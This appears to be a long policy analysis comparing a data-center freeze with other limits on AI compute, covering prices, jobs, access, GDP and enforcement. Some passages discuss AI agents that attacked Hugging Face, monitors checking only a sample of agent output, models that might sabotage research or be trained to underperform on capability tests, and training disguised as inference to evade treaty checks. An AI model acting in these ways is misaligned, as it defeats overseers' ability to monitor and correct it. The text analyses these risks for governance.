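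Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and rising interest rates don't fully explain it. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was common, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, as InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in unemployment and did not find it. The unemployment rate of recent graduates in June to August 2026 was not unusually high for the season, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change that result. This is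 compatible with fewer graduates working in jobs exposed to AI, because a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may be working in a shop instead and would not count as unemployed.

A cap might not have kept those entry-level jobs open. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, even while providers were rationing agents, although total computing power was still growing. Employers also base hiring partly on what they expect AI to do later. Kulveit and colleagues call it anticipatory disinvestment when firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they think a machine will soon have it. A firm that expects a freeze to end after two years therefore has little reason to train someone for a thirty-year career.

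Small firms also seem to be reducing jobs mostly by not hiring. According to a survey in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), they were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off because of AI. This could plausibly lead to dependence on AI even without layoffs, because firms that hire few juniors now will have few experienced people later. Business Today's *The AI hiring crisis* raises this concern about future managers.

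### Who keeps access when capacity is short

Critics object that a cap would leave AI to those who can pay for it. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues from the left that a moratorium meant to stop wealth from concentrating would probably concentrate it further.

Recent shortages give this some support. In November 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek set daily limits for free users of its chatbot, citing insufficient computing power. Some people reached the limit in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). Huxiu's *免费AI的好日子，到头了？* (2026) describes a general move toward offering basic functions for free and reserving better models and larger allowances for subscribers.

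In May 2026, ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month could send requests to its main model at about 13 times the rate of free users, according to figures in 24 Канал's *Эпоха бесплатного ИИ подходит к концу* (2026). Subscribers could send 80 requests every three hours, while free users could send 10 every five hours before a smaller model took over. Free users also got only one message a day in the mode that reasons at length. Companies face unequal access too. The cloud provider CoreWeave began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, Hindustan Times reported. The executives' survey found that larger and more productive firms already use AI more. A shortage would probably extend their lead.

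Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) offers supporters a political answer by treating a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control over AI, rather than as the goal. If that succeeded, the public could decide who gets scarce capacity, for example by reserving some for schools and clinics. If it failed, the public would face the shortage without gaining that control. Supporters can also reply that companies already ration by price without a cap, and that the richest users would buy the most agents anyway. A cap makes the inequality worse only if it takes more from poor users than from rich ones, and providers' behavior so far suggests that it would.

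Limiting inference capacity can reduce dependence on AI while making access more unequal. People who lose access keep their skills, but they may have to live with decisions made by organizations that still have access.

### Practice with weaker systems

felipecalerof makes a different objection to freezing data centers. It would slow the spread of less capable AI, and so lose a chance to "stress-test institutions and culture" before stronger systems arrive. Cultural antibodies come from exposure, after all. A school that has dealt with essays written by chatbots has at least begun to think about what it should examine, and a bank that has caught one faked voice will check the next.

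Whether a cap reduces this practice depends on how companies divide their chips. In the running example, if the division stays the same and the freeze also slows efficiency gains, customers' use and final training runs both fall behind by 14 to 17 months, so the public has as much time as before to get used to each generation. If companies move 20 units from customers to final training runs, those runs fall behind by only four to six months, while customers' use falls behind by 17 to 20 months. The public would then be about 13 months further behind the systems being trained.

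A cap could therefore widen the gap between what companies use and what the public has seen. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, while most of the small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey have never used an agent. Voters and legislators who know AI only as a chatbot may not see the need for rules on systems that do months of work unsupervised.

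One reply is that useful practice doesn't take much capacity. A few thousand schools and offices can discover most of the problems with a new agent, and the rest can learn from them. People can also become dependent while they practice. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who don't use AI will be at a growing disadvantage as more of culture and communication runs through it. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), an essay in favor of pacing AI development, argues that the institutions that would have to adapt are already fragile, and that rapid change may strain them before they learn anything. Both sides are guessing at how fast institutions learn, which nobody has measured for AI.

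### What a shortage removes first

A cap would reduce dependence most if it removed the uses that create it. So far, shortages have mostly removed other things.

| Use | What providers did when chips were short | Dependence it tends to create |
|---|---|---|
| Video generation | OpenAI ended Sora | Low, since few organizations need it to function |
| Free chat | Daily limits and smaller models | Moderate, mainly through lost practice in writing and study |
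| Coding agents for companies | Metering and higher prices, but priority for freed chips | High, since staff may be unable to maintain code they didn't write |

The ratings in the last column are judgments. Their pattern follows from price, because organizations pay most for AI that they can't easily do without. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78 percent of small businesses that used AI said that limiting access would slow their growth. The Chamber lobbies for business and has an interest in that answer, but firms that believe limits would slow their growth will outbid people who want AI to make videos for fun.

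Some of the most consequential uses also need very little computation. If a bank's model reads and writes 10,000 tokens to decide on a loan, the decision costs 10 cents at $10 per million tokens. A cap that raised the price tenfold would bring that to a dollar, still far less than the cost of a loan officer's time. The same is true of sorting job applications or benefit claims, so a cap would do almost nothing to keep people involved in those decisions.

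Long agent tasks are more sensitive to price. A programming job that takes 10 million tokens would cost $100 at the same rate, and $1,000 after a tenfold increase. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, and at that rate the job would take a person 10 to 100 hours. The price increase would therefore raise the agent's cost for each hour of work it replaced from between $1 and $10 to between $10 and $100. Employers might keep a programmer for jobs at the expensive end of that range, but would still have a reason to use the agent for the rest.

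## Counting the economic cost

The high prices that would keep some programmers in work are also the main economic cost of a cap, because customers have to pay them or go without. In the running example, the freeze leaves customers with 60 units of computing power after two years instead of 375. The cost depends on how far the price has to rise before customers want only 60.

### How far prices rise

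The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If it is the same at every price, then:

P₁/P₀ = (Q₀/Q₁)^(1/ε)

Q₀ and P₀ are the quantity and price without the freeze, Q₁ and P₁ are the quantity and price with it, and ε is the elasticity. Here Q₀/Q₁ is 6.25, so the freeze multiplies the price by 2.5 if the elasticity is 2, by 6.25 if it is 1, and by 39 if it is 0.5. If companies also move 20 units from customers to research, the multiples for elasticities of 2 and 1 rise to 3.1 and 9.4.

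These multiples compare prices under the freeze with prices without it, which may be far below today's. If efficiency triples each year and the price of a unit of computing power would otherwise stay the same, the cost of a given piece of work falls by about 89 percent in two years without the freeze. With the freeze, it still falls by 72 percent if the elasticity is 2 and by 31 percent if it is 1. Customers would then mostly miss out on future improvements.

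The best evidence on elasticity comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin et al., 2025) compares companies that sold the same open model at different prices. When a company raised its price by 1 percent, its sales fell by about 1.11 percent, with a standard error of 0.22. A general price rise would have less effect, because customers could not avoid it by switching sellers. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response may not be the customers' own choice. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's data, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that a 1 percent price rise reduces demand by less than 1 percent. Businesses pay high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists move to cheaper models.

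Customers probably respond more strongly to a price rise over two years than from one day to the next. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms take time to decide how much to use AI. Customers can also save computing power by using smaller models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses a hypothetical price list, based on the range of commercial prices in September 2026, in which the best models cost $30 per million output tokens and the smallest cost $1.20. A firm that sent only its hardest requests to the best models could offset much of a price rise.

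But many customers have already made this saving. In December 2025, about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored below 0.6 on the index Demirer and colleagues used, while the best available model scored above 0.7. An elasticity of 1 to 2 seems reasonable for a two-year freeze, but the evidence doesn't rule out a lower value and much higher prices.

### What customers lose and owners gain

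Some customers pay more for computing power, and the sellers gain what those customers lose. Others stop buying and lose the difference between what the work was worth to them and what it would have cost. Nobody gains from this second loss, which economists call deadweight loss.

The table gives each amount as a percentage of what customers would have spent without the freeze. It assumes that the unrestricted price just covers the cost of supply and that the remaining computing power goes to whoever values it most.

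| Two years into the freeze | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price compared with no freeze | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 39 times |
| Customers' total loss | 60% | 183% | 1,050% |
| Gain to owners of computing power | 24% | 84% | 609% |
| Deadweight loss | 36% | 99% | 441% |

If customers would have spent $300 billion a year on inference, the deadweight loss would be about $108 billion a year with an elasticity of 2 and $298 billion with an elasticity of 1. The loss builds up over time, and after one year it would be 14 percent of spending with an elasticity of 2 and 32 percent with an elasticity of 1. The loss would be larger if companies rationed by usage limits instead of price, because some chips would then go to less valuable work.

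The owners gain a windfall because they earn more from chips they already have. This happened on a smaller scale in the shortage of early 2026, when the rent for an H100 rose by 40 percent, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029. A freeze would therefore probably begin when prices were already high.

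AI companies would also lose the sales they could have made with the missing chips. Suppose that, without a freeze, each dollar they spent on computing power for customers brought in $1.50, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in late 2025. With an elasticity of 2, the freeze would reduce their combined profit on inference by 12 percent. With an elasticity of 1, their profit would be 2.7 times as high, although they would have less than a sixth of the computing power to sell. When their leases ran out, much of this profit would pass to the cloud companies that own the chips.

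These profits matter because supporters of a freeze want to restrain the same companies. The companies could spend the money on research or lobbying, and a new competitor couldn't build its own data center to take their customers. Established companies might even come to want the freeze to continue. S. 4214 would require laws sharing the industry's wealth to pass before the freeze ends, but owners could keep the windfall in the meantime.

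A tax on computing power could raise prices as much as a cap would and give the government the money. felipecalerof suggests spending such revenue on preparing for AI's risks. A government could also keep a cap and sell permits to use computing power, as some governments do for carbon emissions. felipecalerof doubts this would suit AI, because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, while the harm from a FLOP depends on what the computation is for.

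### What AI is worth to the people who use it

Surveys give a rough idea of how much consumers could lose. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults how much money they would accept to go without AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the average user wanted $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. This is consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, because anyone who gave up the tools would also save the subscription fee. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

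That total is what consumers would lose without any AI chatbots, far more than they would lose under a freeze. In the running example, companies still had enough capacity for chat and other light uses. A freeze that removed a tenth of the surplus would cost consumers about $18 billion a year. The median user in March wanted only $11.40, so a small number of people account for much of the total value, and they would probably pay to keep their access. The samples matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who take paid online surveys may use AI more than others. The estimate also leaves out the value of AI to businesses.

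The value to businesses should eventually appear as higher productivity, but national statistics show little sign of it so far. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve Board economists, compares output per hour in American industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity seemed to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time. If AI were already raising productivity substantially, growth in the more exposed industries should have pulled further ahead.

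Experiments nevertheless consistently find that AI tools help people do particular tasks faster. Soto and colleagues suggest that these gains may not raise a firm's output, because output depends on more than one task. If programmers write code 10 percent faster but wait just as long for someone to approve it, the firm may release no more software. The survey of 6,000 firms also found that most use AI lightly. In addition, statisticians have trouble measuring output in services, where a fall in prices can look like a fall in production.

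Economists disagree about how large the gains from AI will become. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who finds it difficult to derive very large gains from the tasks that current models perform, with Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive ones. A freeze would cost little in lost productivity if Acemoglu is right, but it could be expensive if Brynjolfsson is. The statistics show little benefit today, but productivity gains from major technologies have historically come years after the investment. Suppose that AI would eventually add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and that a freeze delayed this by a year. Output would then be about half a percent lower in every later year, unless the economy caught up, so much of the cost would come after the freeze had ended.

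### Data centers that nobody builds

A construction freeze would also stop one of the main sources of growth in American investment. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and AI-related investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points of that, according to an estimate by Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). They added up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracted an estimate for imports. Official statistics don't separate AI from other spending, so the total also includes ordinary office computers and software.

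Imports reduce data center spending's contribution to GDP growth because GDP counts only domestic production. Net imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 percentage points off first-quarter growth. Computer equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of an AI data center, according to technology analysts cited by ColoradoBiz, and companies such as Nvidia make many of their products in Asia. Much of the spending that a freeze prevented would therefore have gone abroad.

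Investment has continued to rise. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and business spending on equipment at 21.8 percent, according to the government's second estimate (The Standard, *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*, 2026).

The loss from a freeze could be larger or smaller than these contributions. A contribution to growth measures how much spending has increased, so it would disappear if companies kept spending the same amount. If they stopped building, the existing spending would disappear too, and GDP could fall by more than 0.73 points in the first year. But a construction freeze wouldn't stop investment in software, and some of the workers and materials would go to other projects. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) describes businesses that can't find construction workers because of the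 AI boom, and notes that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025.

Adding all of the lost investment to the customers' losses would count some losses twice, because a data center is valuable mainly for the computation people will buy from it, which the earlier calculation already includes. The additional loss comes from workers and equipment that stay idle, so it would be larger in a recession than in a boom.

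The industry uses much larger numbers. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. Both figures cover all data centers, including those that store email or stream films. "Supported" is also broader than "employed", since such counts usually include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. The figures don't measure what a freeze on construction would cost, because existing data centers would stay open and most of these jobs and taxes would remain.

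Opponents also warn that a freeze would hurt people's savings. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* argues that virtually every American with a retirement account profits from shares in companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. But while Nvidia would lose sales of new chips, companies with large existing data centers could gain from higher prices.

### Safety work that needs inference

Some inference makes people safer, so withholding it harms safety as well as the economy. Security teams, for example, use models to find flaws in software before criminals do. In the earlier estimate, an attempt that used 50 million tokens cost up to $500. At that price, an attacker with one target might need only a few attempts, but a defender who wanted to check 10,000 programs once would spend $5 million. If a freeze made prices 2.5 to 6.25 times as high, the attacker would pay $1,250 to $3,125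 per attempt and the defender would pay $12.5 million to $31 million in total. A large bank could afford its share of this, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software could not.

AI companies also use models to monitor other models. If a monitoring model has a tenth as many parameters as an agent and reads everything the agent writes, monitoring adds about 10 percent to the computation needed for the agent's writing. A cap doesn't change that ratio, since fewer agents need less monitoring. But a cap would raise the revenue a company could earn by using its monitoring chips to serve customers instead, so the company would be more tempted to check only a sample of what its agents do. The danger is greatest with internal agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face, because no customer pays to have them monitored.

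Independent safety researchers usually have fixed budgets. At 2.5 times the price, a grant would buy 40 percent as much computing power as it would without the freeze, and at 6.25 times it would buy 16 percent. The same applies to university laboratories that use AI in medicine or biology. felipecalerof objects that data center moratoriums also affect programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and carries little risk. He also thinks AI is most useful for safety research when models are close to becoming dangerous, so a shortage at that point could do the most damage.

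In a shortage, whether protective uses would disappear before risky ones depends on who pays for them. Mass fraud and spam would probably decline early, while corporate security and drug development would mostly survive. Free software security, independent testing and academic research are more vulnerable, because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the computation. A shortage would reduce some harmful uses, but it could also cut independent safety work while leading companies kept enough chips for their most capable systems.

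A government could reserve some capacity for protective work. In the running example, a reserve of 3 units would take 5 percent of the capacity left for customers. S. 4214 includes no such reserve. If one were added, a regulator would have to stop companies from labeling ordinary research as safety research. AI companies have disclosed little about how their safety teams fared in the shortages of 2025 and 2026, so there is no good record for predicting how those teams would fare under a limit.

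### Electricity bills and local harm

Many supporters of a freeze care more about electricity, water and pollution than about AI itself. AI Now Institute argues that a data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise electricity bills throughout the utility's service area. Brookings recounts that Memphis residents who already faced a high cancer risk feared that turbines at xAI's data center would make the air worse, and that the NAACP sued the company. Other communities complain about noise, bright lights and drought.

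Opponents dispute the effect on bills. Reason says that data center owners pay for new power plants and that this often lowers prices for other customers. It also cites Loudoun County, Virginia, where tax revenue from data centers helped pay for a cut in the car tax. Bills could rise or fall, depending on whether a utility builds new capacity and who pays for it. Brookings notes that estimates of the local effects vary greatly because companies keep much of the necessary data private.

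A freeze would prevent at least some of this harm, and an assessor should count that in its favor. But lower bills and cleaner air are not evidence that a freeze makes AI safer. A gas turbine pollutes just as much whether it powers weather forecasts or AI agents. A quiet data center with its own clean electricity would give neighbors much less to complain about, but it could run just as many agents.

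Governments can also reduce the local harm without limiting inference. In March 2026, President Trump reached an agreement with Google, Microsoft and other companies to protect consumers from higher energy costs, according to WIBC. Brookings wants enforceable rules instead of voluntary promises, and the Ratepayer Protection Act has advanced in the House. If such rules worked, they would give households much of the benefit that supporters expect from a freeze, while data centers kept growing and the number of AI agents grew with them.

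## Comparing limits on inference with limits on AI research

A government worried about more capable AI could restrict only the research and leave data centers alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. A month later, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, defined pacing more specifically. If research passed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest work to serving customers, building applications and making AI safer. IFP thinks a ban on data centers would be a poor substitute because it would also block other uses of new chips.

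### Reserving chips for customers

The AI Futures Project would require every leading AI company to spend a minimum share of its computing power on outside customers. The simplest version of the proposal sets the minimum at 100 percent, as a temporary pause. A company would have to leave idle any chip it couldn't use for customers, so it couldn't train models or run research agents. In the running example, customers would have 100 units of computing power on the first day instead of 60, and 625 after two years instead of 375.

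This pause would not stop all progress. Companies could stockpile training data beforehand and keep making inference more efficient. Exempting safety research would also be hard, because a regulator would have to distinguish it from work that makes models more capable.

A longer-lasting version reserves 70 percent of a company's computation for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on the safety share, along with most of the code. Auditors then wouldn't need to judge what counts as safety research, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay for all the computation and give the results to its competitors.

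But researchers might avoid using the company's newest methods if they had to publish the code, and safety research on outdated methods is less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent, small enough to be acceptable even if companies spent it all on capability research, and raise it once the rules worked. Its model assumes that published safety work helps capability research as much as another 5 percent of computing power would.

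A company could also get customers to do research for it. An outside firm could buy inference, have the model attempt thousands of problems, grade the attempts and sell them back to the company as training data. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying such data and from training on their customers' sessions. Auditors with as much access as a trusted employee would check that inference sold to customers really served them, though the group thinks protected whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough.

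The group modeled the 70/25 rule as starting when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. It found that a fixed share produces most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. The group considers this a defect because it thinks delay is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research.

In the running example, 5 percent of the stock after two years is about 31 units, or 63 with the allowance for spillover from safety work. A construction freeze would leave researchers with 40 to 60 units, so the two policies restrict research by similar amounts at that point. Customers, however, would have 438 units under the rule and 40 to 60 under the freeze.

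### Keeping new models out of research

The AI Futures Project also proposes that companies be allowed to use AI for research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule wouldn't limit computing power. Companies could still sell newer models, so the public would probably have each model for months before it could help build its successor. People outside the company would have time to discover its faults. A model inclined to sabotage research, or to train its successor to share its goals, would also have to wait longer for the chance.

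In August 2026, a nine-month limit would have restricted Anthropic to models that finished training by November 2025. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's research as late as February 2026 and 26 percent by August. This suggests that the limit would have excluded nearly all of the research Claude led in August.

In the running example, companies would keep all 250 units for R&D after two years. If efficiency triples each year, a nine-month-old model does about 44 percent as much work per chip as a new one. If agents do all the research labor and output is the square root of the product of labor and experiments, research would be about a third slower. It might hardly slow at all if experiments were the bottleneck. The effect could be larger if older models couldn't do some tasks no matter how many chips they used.

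According to the group's modeling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the 70/25 rule while AI is weak, and slower progress once it is strong. The nine-month rule also has more effect if AI would otherwise improve itself quickly. People who doubt this have less reason to oppose the rule, since they should expect it to change little.

Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with practice. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raised two further objections. Companies could accumulate more capable models without learning from practical use whether they were safe, and it is hard to define when training ends. For example, a company that keeps fine-tuning an old model could claim that training ended years ago.

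### Capping and taxing research

The blogger felipecalerof would limit R&D compute directly. Each company would have a yearly cap on R&D compute, including experiments, data generation and failed runs. It would also pay a tax that rose as it approached the cap, though small developers would pay nothing. A separate cap on individual training runs would prevent a company from using its whole allowance on one model. In the running example, final runs normally use 4 of the 40 R&D units, so without this second cap companies could make them ten times as large.

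The regulator could raise the cap over time, or raise it for a company that showed it could manage faster progress safely. If the cap stayed at 40 units for two years, customers could have the other 585. If the cap grew 1.5-fold a year, research would have 90 units by then and customers 535.

felipecalerof prefers caps for dangers that may appear suddenly, such as losing control of a model, and taxes for harms that grow gradually. A tax lets companies continue the research they value most, but the regulator has to guess how they will respond. In the earlier model of how companies divide their chips, the tax on a research chip would have to be 8.75 times what the chip could earn from customers to hold research at 40 of 625 units. If companies valued research twice as highly as the regulator assumed, they would use about 75 units despite the tax. A cap would still hold them to 40.

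Companies could try to evade the cap by splitting into several firms, each with its own allowance. A per-company limit might also restrain only the leaders and let weaker developers catch up. felipecalerof suggests checking a company's R&D figure by subtracting the computing power it uses for inference from its total, but this fails if the company labels research as inference.

To slow job losses, felipecalerof proposes a separate tax on serving customers, with higher rates for more capable models. A flat tax per token would apply equally to AI that helps people do their jobs and AI that replaces them. The higher rates assume that more capable models are more likely to replace workers, so the government would introduce them only if employment data supported that assumption. If job losses instead depended on the total amount of AI use, a flat tax would be better.

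Regulators have no simple measure of capability to base these rates on. Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how high the tax can go. If a leading model can do a job for $100 before tax and an open model can do it for $150, a tax of more than $50 would make the open model cheaper.

### Banning large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twelfth of the computation needed for the 100-billion-parameter model in this report's first example. American and Chinese inspectors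 would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared building, where inspectors could monitor it.

Existing models could keep running, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the training limit by mid-2025. Their owners could train them further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, since a 10^24 FLOP training run would otherwise produce a stronger model each year. The restrictions don't list research into running existing models more efficiently, so customers might still run more agents on the same chips.

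Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but the treaty's council could limit annual production to replacements and "modest expansion". If the council allowed the stock to grow by 10 percent a year, the treaty would work much like a capacity cap, and the running example would reach 121 units after two years instead of 625.

The treaty's measures to prevent secret training could also restrict inference. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, limit the chips' FLOP/s or memory speed, or restrict the number formats they use. Slow connections hinder training much more than inference. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too vulnerable to tampering for remote monitoring, so inspectors would probably have to be on site continuously at first.

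The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues say that governments would also need to control inference if a model could cause a catastrophe while running or could do a substantial part of AI research. These controls would be more invasive, because inspectors would have to examine what a model was doing. In the following year, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research. Neither development clearly meets the draft's conditions for controlling inference, but governments signing a treaty now would have less reason to leave inference uncontrolled.

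Companies could also use more inference to make up for less training. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who worked on this during a MIRI fellowship, found that on a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million rather than 111,000) to match the score of models trained with 10^25 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla's general estimate is higher, with a 90% cut in training computation requiring about 25 times as much inference. Extra tokens eventually stop helping, so the training limit would still matter.

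Ruiloba Portilla is more concerned about companies using cheap inference to write training data. By Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on one collection of AI tests has fallen about 73-fold a year. Under the treaty, a company could train an existing 100-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens of such data before reaching 10^23 FLOP, though inspectors would have to approve the training if it used more than about 17 billion tokens.

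### One test for all of them

The table compares the policies after two years, on the assumption that companies keep adding chips at the same rate except under the freeze, and that they serve customers with any chips they can't use for research.

| Policy | Units for capability research | Units for customers | Effect on dependence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 250 | 375 | Grows as models improve and spread | None from the policy |
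| Construction freeze | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 | Agents spread more slowly, chat hardly changes | Much higher prices |
| All computing power for customers | 0 | 625 | Existing models spread faster | Few better models |
| 70/25 rule | 31 to 63 | 438 | More capacity for slowly improving models | Later improvements and auditing |
| Nine-month rule | 250, with older agents | 375 | Public gets to know models before they assist research | Slower research and auditing |
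| R&D cap of 40 units | 40 | 585 | More capacity for slowly improving models | Later improvements and auditing |
| MIRI's treaty | Small approved runs only | Up to 625 | Existing models spread faster | No stronger models and intrusive inspections |

The number of agents depends on efficiency as well as chips. If efficiency still triples each year under the 70/25 rule, customers can run 66 times as many agents after two years as at the start, compared with 56 times without a limit. But cutting research should slow efficiency gains. Suppose efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research doubles, as in the earlier estimate for a freeze, and the rule cuts research inputs to between an eighth and a quarter of what they would have been. Efficiency then rises two- to threefold in two years, and customers can run 15 to 22 times as many agents as at the start.

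The 70/25 rule could therefore reduce the number of agents even though it gives customers more chips. A freeze would reduce the number further, to roughly three to nine times the starting number. The 100 percent rule would allow over ten times the starting number even if efficiency didn't improve.

More inference from slowly improving models could either increase or reduce harmful dependence. Handing work to AI would be cheaper for firms, so their staff might lose skills sooner. But schools and governments would have longer to get used to each generation of models, and the gap between companies' internal models and the ones the public knew would be smaller. A freeze could widen that gap if companies moved chips from serving customers to training.

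The policies would also affect the economy differently. If the elasticity of demand is between 1 and 2, the 70/25 rule would make computing power 7 to 14 percent cheaper than it would be without a limit, because customers would have more chips. The freeze would make it 2.5 to 6.25 times as expensive. The main downside of limiting research is that better models would arrive later. IFP warns that this could delay new medicines and other scientific advances, but nobody has a reliable estimate of their value.

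Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use many of them for research. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would reach 225 units, and the 70/25 rule would leave customers with 158. That is less than half what they would have with no limit and faster growth, but far more than under the freeze. Capability research would have 11 units, or 23 with spillover.

### How the comparison changes over time

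A fixed share of a growing stock allows research to keep growing, while a freeze doesn't.

| Units for capability research | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| 70/25 rule | 5 | 13 | 31 | 78 |
| 70/25 rule with spillover | 10 | 25 | 63 | 156 |
| Freeze, same division | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Freeze, 20 units moved to research | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

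The rule immediately takes 35 of the 40 units that companies use for research, while the freeze only stops them from adding more. Over the first two years, capability research would have 29 to 57 unit-years of computing power under the rule, compared with 80 to 120 under the freeze and 229 without a limit.

After that, the freeze becomes stricter. The 70/25 rule always leaves 12.5 percent of the computing power that research would otherwise have had, or 25 percent if safety work has the assumed spillover. A freeze with the same division leaves 16 percent after two years and 6 percent after three. It would leave less than the rule after about 27 months, or about 18 months with spillover. The allocation rule would therefore slow research more under a two-year restriction, while the freeze may slow it more under a longer one.

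The government could also tighten the rule as the stock grew. To keep capability research at 5 units, it would have to cut the permitted share from 5 percent to 0.8 percent after two years. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capability of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. Companies might train models to do badly on these tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks and reviewing the companies' research.

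Ideally, the group would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below, for example, 1 percent a month. Companies with good safeguards could then move faster. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would press for low ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are easier to apply equally, whether they cover total computing power or only the part used for research.

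### The case for the blunter cap

To enforce a capacity cap, inspectors only have to find and count chips, without knowing what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to find, but would add little to a large country's inference capacity.

Rules that protect inference depend on separating it from research, and small errors in separating them can matter a great deal. After two years of the 70/25 rule, customers have 438 units and capability research has 31. If companies secretly used a tenth of the customers' units for capability research, that research would have 75 units, more than twice the legal amount. Under a freeze, companies would have no reason to hide research, because they could legally divide their chips as they liked.

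Distinguishing training from inference is easier than distinguishing research from service. Training usually makes fuller use of each chip and needs faster connections, so a monitoring program could look for those patterns. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 percent. A government determined to break a treaty could disguise training as inference by slowing it to 20 percent, and might accept needing twice the time or twice the chips.

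Even a test that perfectly detected training would not be enough to enforce the 70/25 rule or a cap on R&D compute, because research agents use inference too. Ord has argued that the effects of growing inference on AI governance depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train better models. To tell these uses apart, an auditor would have to examine the agents' work or records of who requested it.

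METR's access to Anthropic suggests that this kind of audit is possible inside a cooperative company. But another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that the access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it when an audit threatened to restrict its research. The government would have to make access compulsory, as it does for bank examiners. A freeze would need inspectors too, but they wouldn't have to see companies' research or customers' private conversations.

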